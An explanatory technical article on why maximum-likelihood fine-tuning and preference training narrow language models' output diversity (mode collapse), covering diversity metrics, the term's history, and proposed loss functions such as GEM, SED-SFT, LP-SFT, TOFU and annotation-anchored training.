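# Why maximum likelihood training and single-response preference labels push language models toward one answer per prompt

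## How a language model comes to have one answer or many

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. Many requests, such as asking for a riddle or an idea for a Mother's Day present, have several good answers. Yet a chatbot will often give the same answer, or a rewording of it, each time somebody asks. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that the model's probability is concentrated on one or a few answers even though others are equally acceptable.

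Researchers have argued since 2022 about why language models tend toward one answer per prompt. Two common training practices are suspected causes. Developers usually train a model to make a single reference answer likely for each prompt (maximum likelihood), and when they collect preferences, they usually record only which of two responses was preferred.

### Each reply is a draw

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every possible first token, and the software picks one at random in proportion. The model then computes new probabilities for the second token, given the prompt and the first token, and so on until the software picks an end marker. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the steps:

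π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. The response distribution gives the probability of every possible response to a fixed prompt, and each reply a user sees is a single draw from it.

Because token probabilities multiply, modest differences per token become enormous over a sentence. At 0.7 per token, a given thirty-token sentence comes up about twice in 100,000 draws. At 0.99 per token, it comes up about 74 times in 100. The second case is realistic, since *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) describes an OpenAI model that frequently gave most tokens of a stock reply a probability above 99%.

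Users mostly care about answers, though, and one answer has many wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different responses with the same content, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, A and B, and people give A 60% of the time and B 40%. A model could match that split, give A 95% of the time, or always give A, and a user who asks only once couldn't tell which.

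### The stages of training

Several rounds of training produce a chatbot's response distribution. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every round.

The first round produces a base model, which learns only to predict text. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing likelihood. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and similar material, then on another 100 billion tokens that lean toward mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included some instruction data and reasoning traces in those 100 billion tokens, so the boundary with later stages is a little blurred.

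Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts, each paired with a reference response from a person or another model. The loss is again cross-entropy, now on the response given the prompt. According to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before answering, trained at this stage on about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces from just two teacher models. The "Instruct" version, which answers directly, started from the Think SFT model and trained on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider set of sources.

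Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a preference label marking the better response. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then train the language model to maximize that score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model it started from. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and gave the penalty a weight, beta, of 0.05. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers paired a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and labeled the strong model's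 response the winner, without anyone judging the individual pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs prompts and an automatic check, but no reference wording to imitate. In Olmo 3, the software samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them, for instance 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known one and 0 if not. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. Ettinger and colleagues write that the aim is to "maximize the expected reward", and they dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For open-ended chat, another language model does the scoring, so those rewards are less verifiable than the name suggests. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 skip the intermediate stages and go straight from the base model to RLVR.

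### Measuring how many answers there are

The simplest measure is collision probability, the chance that two independent responses give the same answer. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, so for the 60/40 prompt it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Its inverse, 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9, is the effective number of answers. The name fits because a model with n equally likely answers scores exactly n.

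Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how unpredictable a draw is. For a 60/40 split, it is 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Raising e to that power gives a second version of the effective number, here 1.96.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The order of p and q matters because KL(p‖q) is an average over p. If p is the people's 60/40 split and q is a model's 95/5 split, then KL(p‖q) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = 0.56, while KL(q‖p) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) = 0.33.

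| Model's split between A and B | Entropy (nats) | Collision probability | Effective answers (inverse collision) | KL(people‖model) | KL(model‖people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.20 | 0.905 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 100/0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.51 |

In the bottom row, the model never answers B. Its KL divergence from people is infinite when averaged over people's answers, but only 0.51 nats when averaged over the model's own. Maximum likelihood training on people's answers reduces the first divergence. The RLHF penalty uses the second, with the reference model in place of people. If the reference model answered 60/40, dropping B entirely would add a penalty of 0.026 units of reward at Kirk and colleagues' beta of 0.05.

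An effective number can mislead when reported alone. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time, fifty from each of 15 models, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% chose "river" and the rest were spread across rarer metaphors. The entropy version of the effective number was 1.86, close to the value of 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. The inverse collision probability for these responses cannot exceed 1.4, since river alone contributes 0.72 to the sum of squares. The entropy version is higher because it gives rare answers more weight. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the top answer, which seems the right practice.

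### Within a prompt, across prompts, between models

The metaphors in that pool also come from fifteen models, and a pool like that can be narrow for more than one reason. A response distribution describes the variety across repeated responses to one prompt. Kirk and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scoring the variety within each set of 16, and averaging the scores. To measure variety across prompts, they scored the first responses to all the prompts as one set.

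A model that always answers A to this prompt, and has a different fixed answer for every other prompt, has plenty of variety across prompts but none within a prompt. Variety can also be lost across prompts. In an anecdote that janus relays from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, a model was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever their opening.

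A model's collapse to one answer is separate from its similarity to other models. Imagine ten models, six of which always answer A and four of which always answer B. Every one of them has collapsed, but a user who consulted all ten would see the human 60/40 split. Two models that both kept the 60/40 split would agree with each other 52% of the time, even though neither had collapsed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports repetition within one model and similarity between models as separate results. So does *The One-Word Census* (2026), which gave 105 models short "Name a…" requests up to eight times each. Its scores include the share of a model's answers that are distinct and how rare those answers are among the other models, and a model that constantly repeats itself can still score well on rarity.

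### When one answer is what people want

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight categories by which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one correct answer but several routes to it, so the method may vary but the number should not. For riddles, stories and advice, repeating an answer is a loss, since a user who asks again usually wants something else.

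It is harder to decide whether a model should vary its answers on uncertain facts and opinions. If a model gives a claim an 80% probability, answering "probably" every time serves the user better than answering "yes" four times out of five and "no" the other time. That doesn't mean a model should always take the same side on a question where people reasonably disagree. Jain and colleagues class advice and opinions among the requests where responses should vary in perspective.

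Lost variety means fewer correct answers in search, where a program samples many responses and keeps the best. Such programs depend on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose A and B are now two methods for a hard problem and only B works. If a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, eight samples include B with probability 1 − 0.6⁸ = 0.98. With a 95/5 split, that probability drops to 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several groups who saw variety, as measured by pass@k, decline after SFT or reinforcement learning.

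The essayist Gwern suggests in *Generative AI mode collapse* why developers have tolerated this loss of variety. The training that causes it also improves the first reply a casual user sees, and only people who compare many replies notice the loss.

### Where the term came from

The term "mode collapse" predates chatbots. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution. The term described a common failure of generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a second network that learns to detect fakes. These generators often ended up producing only a few kinds of image.

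In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the phrase to language models in a forum post comparing OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

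janus's first guess at the cause was overfitting: the fine-tuning data perhaps contained many evasive replies to controversial questions, and the bug question looked like one of those. The guess seemed less adequate once text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same ending to an odd comic story that was unlikely to resemble anything in its fine-tuning data. The post settled on RLHF, and said so in its original title.

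That was wrong about this model. Eleven days later, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. Commenters then found OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly, because the rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, and OpenAI had not said how it trained those.

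A further post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which had actually been trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 was gone, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, though the comparison covered only four prompts. The post suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF limits how far entropy can fall, whereas ordinary SFT usually has no such penalty. One commenter objected that next-token entropy can be high even when the responses all mean much the same thing, since a model may have many choices at each token and still produce stories that all end in a wedding.

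Controlled experiments followed. Kirk and colleagues, who described the earlier discussion as speculation, compared SFT and RLHF versions of the same 7-billion-parameter base model and found less variety per prompt after RLHF. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) made the commenter's distinction explicit by measuring variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished outputs. It found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

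The term no longer implies a particular cause. *PRISM* (2026) uses it for the loss of variety after both SFT and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues prefer "output diversity collapse", and find that the stage at which it happens varies with the training data. Their comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the data from other differences between the models, but it supports janus's first guess more than the one in the title.

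## What maximum likelihood does to the answers it is not shown

In principle, maximum likelihood training should keep B among the model's answers. The cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, plus KL(data‖model), which is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to any answer found in the data.

With enough data it does. Suppose the training set contains the 60/40 prompt a thousand times, 600 times with answer A and 400 times with answer B. If the model gives A probability q, its average loss is

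L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6. The loss there is 0.673 nats, which is the entropy of the people's answers and the lowest loss any model can reach. A model that gives A 95% and B 5% has a loss of 1.23 nats, and the loss grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero.

### One reference per prompt

SFT data, by contrast, usually have one reference response for each prompt. Even when a prompt repeats, the responses soon diverge. After a dozen tokens, the text so far is often unique in the dataset, and the model has only one example of what comes next. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training toward a one-hot target, a distribution with probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on every other token. The loss is then −ln q, where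 q is the probability the model gives the observed token. It is 0.51 at q = 0.6, 0.05 at q = 0.95, and zero only at q = 1.

How far a model can lower its training loss depends on whether it can tell the prompts apart. Suppose there are a thousand different prompts, each of which people would answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the training data records one person's answer to each. A model that cannot distinguish the prompts has to use the same split for all of them, and its loss is lowest, at 0.673, when that split is 60/40. If the model can distinguish them, it can memorize the thousand recorded answers and bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero.

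Suppose it gives each recorded answer a probability of 0.99, so its training loss is 0.01 nats. If new people answered the same prompts, they would match the recorded answers 52% of the time. The model's average loss on their answers would be 0.52 × 0.01 + 0.48 × 4.61 = 2.2 nats, more than three times that of the 60/40 model. This would not show up in the training loss or in a count of the model's answers over all thousand prompts, which would still be about 60% A and 40% B.

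Real language models fall somewhere between these extremes. The same parameters compute the probabilities for every prompt, so an update that raises A on one prompt tends to raise it on similar prompts too. If the reference answers for those prompts are B, later updates raise B, and the model ends up near a mixture of the two. A model that sees each example only once or twice also has little chance to memorize it. Developers can measure the loss on held-out examples and stop training when it starts to rise.

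Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that the neglect of unseen answers matters less in pretraining, because the datasets are so large, but is particularly severe in SFT, where data are limited in both size and coverage.

### What one update does to every other token

The gradient of the loss makes the process easier to see. For each token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score called a logit, z, and converts the logits to probabilities:

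p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If the reference token, or label, is token i, the loss is −ln p_i = −z_i + ln Σ_k exp(z_k). Its derivative with respect to z_j is p_j for any other token and p_i − 1 for the label. Training moves against the gradient, so each logit changes in proportion to

(1 for the label, 0 for any other token) − p_j

or, in short, label minus probability.

Li and colleagues work through a case with four tokens. The model gives them probabilities [0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1], and the third is the label. The update is

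[0, 0, 1, 0] − [0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1] = [−0.4, −0.3, 0.8, −0.1]

The label's logit gains exactly what the other logits lose, so the update splits into one transfer from each of the other tokens:

0.4 × [−1, 0, 1, 0] + 0.3 × [0, −1, 1, 0] + 0.1 × [0, 0, 1, −1]

(The published paper prints the first vector as [−1, 0, 0, 1], which would send token 1's loss to token 4 instead of the label.)

In a real network, the update changes the parameters, which in turn changes the logits. If we pretend that training can adjust the logits directly, one update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to roughly 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. After five updates, the label's probability is 0.84.

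Every other token's logit falls, however sensible that token would have been. Li and colleagues give the example of training on "I like coffee", which lowers the logit of "tea". The size of the fall depends only on the probability the model already gives a token, so a plausible alternative falls further than an absurd one. In the four-token case the alternatives started in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1, and after five updates the ratio is about 2 : 1.8 : 1. (A falling logit doesn't always mean a falling probability. If the model strongly favors one wrong token, the drop in that token can lift all the others for a while.)

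The updates also never stop on their own, because the push on the label, 1 − p, shrinks but never reaches zero. It is 0.16 after those five updates and 0.01 once the label's probability reaches 0.99. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes a method for changing individual facts in a model, also objects that cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, even when the answer is already likely enough. In practice, developers stop training when the held-out loss rises or after a fixed number of steps, which takes no account of the alternatives that are left.

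Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, measured how many plausible alternatives a model loses during fine-tuning. They took base models' solutions to mathematics problems and, at each token, listed the alternatives to which the base model gave at least 5% probability. They then fine-tuned the models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 prompts with model-written responses, and counted how many of the listed alternatives had dropped below 0.1%. With ordinary cross-entropy, between 3.7% and 13.3% of them fell below that level.

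So most alternatives, at least those above that threshold, remain after a normal round of SFT, but the losses can add up over a long response. If each alternative has an independent 10% chance of disappearing, the chance that all ten alternatives needed for a solution remain is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

### Ten passes over the same problems

The protections can also fail. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on about 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with worked solutions. They made ten passes over the data and tested checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem to estimate how often a model solved it.

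Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. On grade-school word problems, Gemma's later checkpoints gave fewer distinct final answers, used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, and produced solutions that were closer in meaning. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model was putting most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

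A model can get better at one attempt and worse at several. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each of them half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. After more training, it always solves one problem and solves the other 20% of the time. Pass@1 has risen to 0.6, but pass@4 has fallen to 0.80, the average of 1 and 1 − 0.8⁴. Extra attempts don't help on the problem it always solves, and four attempts often aren't enough for the other.

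Dang and colleagues turn this into a bound. If ρ is the model's success rate on a problem, then over all test problems, for k of at least 2,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2)

Training lowered the average error, which raises the bound, but it also increased the variance, which lowers the bound. Success rates on individual problems moved toward 0 and 1, as expected if the model settles on one answer per problem and that answer is sometimes wrong.

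Their explanation starts from a much simpler model, a linear classifier that chooses between two labels. It computes a score from its weights and gives the right label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Once the weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them doubles every score and lowers the loss on every example. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so the weights keep growing.

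When the classifier gets a test example wrong with a score of −2, the right label has a 12% chance of being drawn, and eight draws include it 64% of the time. Doubling the weights lowers those figures to 1.8% and 14%. When Dang and colleagues trained a classifier with 1,000 weights on two overlapping clouds of points, its pass@k fell while its pass@1 rose, as in the language models. They say only that a similar process is likely in large models, and the shared pattern doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

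To remedy this, they averaged the weights of the checkpoint from the end of the first pass with those of a later checkpoint, in equal parts. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1. Unlike the plain checkpoints, it improved on both measures as the later checkpoint got more training. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data.

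Raising the sampling temperature (a number that divides all the logits) shrinks inflated scores, but a plain checkpoint did not match the pass@k of the final averaged model at any temperature tried, up to 1.6. High temperatures also made the answers less accurate. So the later training had changed more than the model's overall confidence, and mixing in the early weights could largely undo whatever it had changed.

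The effect was weaker with broader data. Dang and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science and coding questions, and tested it on competition problems. Variety still shrank, and pass@16 and pass@32 improved more slowly after a while but did not fall.

### Testing the account by changing the loss

If variety is lost because every alternative loses probability and nothing stops the updates, a loss without those properties should preserve more of it. Li and colleagues designed one called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization). Its prototype lowers only the logit of the token the model currently ranks first, and stops as soon as the label ranks first. In the four-token case, with small steps, it takes probability from token 1 until tokens 1 and 2 are level, then from both in turn. It stops near [0.30,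 0.30, 0.30, 0.10], with the label just ahead. Cross-entropy would continue toward [0, 0, 1, 0].

The version they trained is softer. Instead of label minus probability, the update is label minus q, where q is a sharpened copy of the model's distribution:

q_j = p_j^(1/β) / Σ_k p_k^(1/β)

This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. With β = 1, GEM is cross-entropy, and as β approaches 0, it approaches the prototype. The main experiments used β = 0.7, which in the four-token case gives an update of about [−0.46, −0.31, 0.83, −0.06]. The top token loses more than under cross-entropy, and the rarest token loses less.

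Li and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback for three passes, using either GEM or cross-entropy. The entropy of the next-token distribution was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. Single responses were about equally good. On a chat test, the estimated win rate against GPT-4's answers was 24.9% for GEM and 24.5% for cross-entropy. When a reward model picked the best of 32 responses, the win rates were 50.4% and 47.3%. On programming problems, the two methods performed equally well with one attempt, but pass@100 was 82.5% for GEM and 75.5% for cross-entropy. Results were similar for four other models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. On the chat test, GEM's advantage at best-of-32 shrank steadily as β rose from 0.7 to 1, as the account predicts.

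At β = 0.7, though, GEM has no stopping rule, so these results don't show that the rule works. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proved that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed at temperature β. Training therefore divides the logits by 0.7 and fits the resulting sharper distribution to the labels, and the model then samples from the flatter distribution given by the undivided logits.

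With a one-hot target, GEM's loss is still lowest when the label has probability 1, but GEM approaches that point more slowly. By the time the sharpened distribution gives the label 99% against a single rival, the updates are close to zero, and the model still samples the rival about 4% of the time. With unlimited 60/40 data, GEM would settle at about 57/43, slightly flatter than people's answers. In theory, training with cross-entropy and sampling at a higher temperature could give the same distribution. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that SFT ends long before either loss reaches its minimum, so in practice the two methods produce different models.

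The obvious way to flatten the distribution, adding an entropy bonus to the cross-entropy loss, can damage the responses. When Li and colleagues tried it, they got responses with fragments of other languages and stray code in the middle of sentences. They blame an entropy gradient that becomes infinite for very rare tokens. That explanation looks doubtful, because Klypa and Cherednichenko show that the infinity disappears when the gradient is taken with respect to the logits. The size of the vocabulary may be enough to explain the problem. Llama has about 128,000 tokens, and giving each an extra millionth of probability adds up to almost 13%, nearly all of it on tokens that don't fit.

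It matters, then, where in a response a loss encourages variety. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds a term only at positions where the model is unsure, meaning that its two most likely tokens have a low combined probability. In the paper's best setting, these were the least certain 30% of positions. The loss there is −ln p + (p − ½)², where p is the label's probability. This loss still pushes p toward 1, even though the added term is smallest at p = ½, because the slope of the sum, −1/p + 2p − 1, reaches zero only at p = 1. But the added term makes the slope at p = 0.9 −0.31 instead of −1.11, so SED-SFT, like GEM, slows the push toward certainty.

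On competition problems, the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model that Chen and colleagues trained with SED-SFT had less wording in common between its responses. They measured this with Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping words and phrases, which was 43.1 for cross-entropy, 38.5 for GEM and 35.6 for SED-SFT. They then gave each model the same reinforcement learning and averaged its accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks:

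| Loss used in SFT | Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | Llama-3.2-3B after RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.3 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| GEM | 20.6 | 32.7 | 40.9 | 55.5 |
| SED-SFT at every position | 21.5 | 35.1 | 42.2 | 56.6 |
| SED-SFT at uncertain positions | 22.0 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 57.2 |

GEM produced more varied text than cross-entropy but was less accurate on both models. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to positions where only one token is right, such as the result of a sum, and where more variety means more mistakes. SED-SFT's advantage is less solid than it appears in the table. For Llama, applying the term to the least certain 50% or 20% of positions, instead of 30%, reduced the gain over cross-entropy from 2.1 points to less than 0.1.

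They also tested dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss at each token by the probability the model already gives the label. Xie and colleagues show how to recover the target implied by any loss, by subtracting its gradient with respect to each logit from the model's current probabilities. In the four-token case, cross-entropy's target is [0, 0, 1, 0], while DFT's is the softer [0.32, 0.24, 0.36, 0.08]. DFT's target also approaches one-hot as the label's probability rises. When that probability is low, DFT barely changes the model, so the model learns mostly from references it would have produced anyway.

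DFT narrowed the models more than cross-entropy did. Chen and colleagues measured a Self-BLEU of 51.3, and Wang and colleagues found that about 70% of the base model's plausible alternatives fell below 0.1% probability. Weaker updates alone evidently don't preserve variety if they still push the model toward the answers it already gives the highest probability.

Wang and colleagues tried to protect the alternatives directly with a loss called LP-SFT. It lets the label's probability rise as far as 1 but penalizes changes from the base model's ratios among the other likely tokens. In the four-token case, it would resist the change from 4 : 3 : 1 to 2 : 1.8 : 1. With LP-SFT, only 0.8% to 1.8% of plausible alternatives fell below 0.1% probability. For Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, pass@16 on a set of mathematics problems was 87.6%, against 81.0% with cross-entropy. Pass@1 was also higher,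 at 54.7% against 45.2%, but the base model had scored 69.5% before fine-tuning. Much of LP-SFT's advantage therefore came from preserving mathematical skill, and the comparison gives little evidence about variety itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy did better than LP-SFT at mathematics.

### Ignorance and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko divide the damage from SFT into "ignorance", the failure to learn rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and "forgetting", the loss of what the model learned in pretraining. They treat GEM as a remedy for forgetting. They address ignorance with focal loss, borrowed from computer vision, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ so that tokens the model already predicts well count for less. Their own loss, TOFU (short for tempered focal), combines the two remedies.

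They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with machine-generated responses, and sampled ten responses to each test prompt. The table gives their results for Mistral-12B. Another language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Self-BLEU, story endings | Quality, story endings | Self-BLEU, short questions | Quality, short questions |
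|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

The other models mostly followed the same pattern, except Qwen-3-8B, which had already been post-trained and whose story endings overlapped slightly less after SFT than before. TOFU also led on NoveltyBench, which counts responses as different only if they differ in meaning. The base models' lower quality scores show that some of their variety was not worth keeping. Another loss in the comparison, λ-PR, reduced Mistral's overlap on short questions to 2.9, but quality dropped to 2.0.

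Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of focal loss and GEM as support for their two proposed causes. The evidence for ignorance is weaker than it looks, because focal loss also greatly reduces training on labels that are already likely. At the setting they used, γ = 3, a label with a probability of 0.9 gets less than 1/250 of the gradient it would get from cross-entropy. The experiment cannot show whether focal loss preserves variety because it favors rare patterns or because it nearly stops updating the model once the label is likely.

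The experiment shows that narrowing doesn't require many repetitions. The models made a single pass over Alpaca, so they had little opportunity to memorize its responses, yet with cross-entropy the overlap on short questions more than tripled. They were also tested on separate sets of prompts. A one-hot target explains why a model becomes certain of the answers it has seen, but its answers to other prompts can narrow only if something carries over from the training prompts. That could be a general tendency toward confidence or whatever the 52,000 responses have in common.

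## When fine-tuning data narrow a model and when they widen it

Models pick up what the responses in a fine-tuning set have in common. Whether that narrows a model depends on how varied the model was beforehand, which explains why two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that more fine-tuning data made models' answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that more data brought the variety of models' answers to the level of the people who supplied the data, even when the models started out far too narrow.

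### Better fit, less variety

Springer and colleagues first compared base models with the instruction-following versions released by the same developers. They used Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 at four sizes from 1 to 70 billion. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. They measured variety as the entropy of these labels, averaged over the attributes.

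Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Prompting for ideas before the story, or for up to 32 different stories in one reply, narrowed the gap in variety between base and instruction-tuned models but did not close it.

The released versions had also gone through preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch, then applied only SFT, using one pass over Tulu 3, a public collection of about 940,000 prompts with responses. The models that best predicted held-out Tulu responses wrote the least varied stories, and adding more training examples reduced variety further.

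Memorization is a poor explanation for this pattern, because variety fell as held-out predictions improved, and more data make memorizing harder. Springer and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning responses are narrow in content, and that a model becomes narrow by fitting them well. Larger models fit them better, which would explain why they lose more variety.

The evidence on size comes mainly from the released models, though. After SFT, the three models trained from scratch scored 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 on the story test, in order of size. These scores don't decline with size, although the base versions became more varied as they got larger.

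### Separating content from wording

Developers want a model to learn how to write a good response, without necessarily learning which topics or settings the fine-tuning data favor. Springer and colleagues separate the two by writing the probability of a response as

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Here z is the content of the response, such as a story's topic, setting and characters. R is the probability of that content given the prompt, and Q is the probability of the exact wording given the prompt and the content.

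Suppose a base model writes bad stories, setting a quarter of them in a village, a quarter in a city, a quarter in a desert and a quarter on a ship. The fine-tuning stories are well written, but 85% take place in a village and 5% in each of the other settings. SFT on these stories improves the quality of the writing (Q) but also replaces the model's distribution over settings (R), so the effective number of settings (the inverse collision probability) drops from 4 to about 1.4. The goal is to learn the new Q while keeping the old R.

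Their method, annotation-anchored training, does this by turning the content into text:

1. Before pretraining, a language model adds short tags to each passage of the training documents, such as a topic, a location or the names of people. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text that follows them.
2. For SFT, each example consists of a prompt, tags describing the reference response, and the response itself. The loss covers the response but leaves out the tags, so no update directly pushes the model toward the tags in the fine-tuning data. (In 0.3% of examples the loss includes the tag names, though not their values, to keep the format stable.)
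3. When a user sends a prompt, the model generates tags first and then a response that fits them. The user sees only the response.

In one example, the tags included Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, and the story was based on them. The model trained with ordinary SFT began a story about a young girl named Alice.

| Story variety score | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
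| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Same, but without generating tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered the score by 1.68 and the anchored method lowered it by 0.26, hence the paper's claim of six times less collapse. At the two smaller sizes, the anchored method's drop was 3.7 and 2.3 times smaller than ordinary SFT's. The gap also depends on the judge: when GPT-5.4 labeled the stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter models, the anchored model's lead was 0.71 instead of 1.42. Both methods had about the same accuracy on standard tests, including 36.4% against 35.4% on grade-school mathematics.

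The last row of the table supports the split between content and wording. Without the tags, the anchored models were about as narrow as those with ordinary SFT, so the extra variety came from the tags. The evidence that the tags have to be in the pretraining data is weaker. A 1-billion-parameter model that first saw tags during SFT scored only 7.06, but its SFT loss also included the tags, so the comparison changed two things at once. The question matters in practice because tagging the pretraining documents took about three days on eight H100 processors, a day longer than pretraining the largest of the three models, though developers can reuse the tags for later models.

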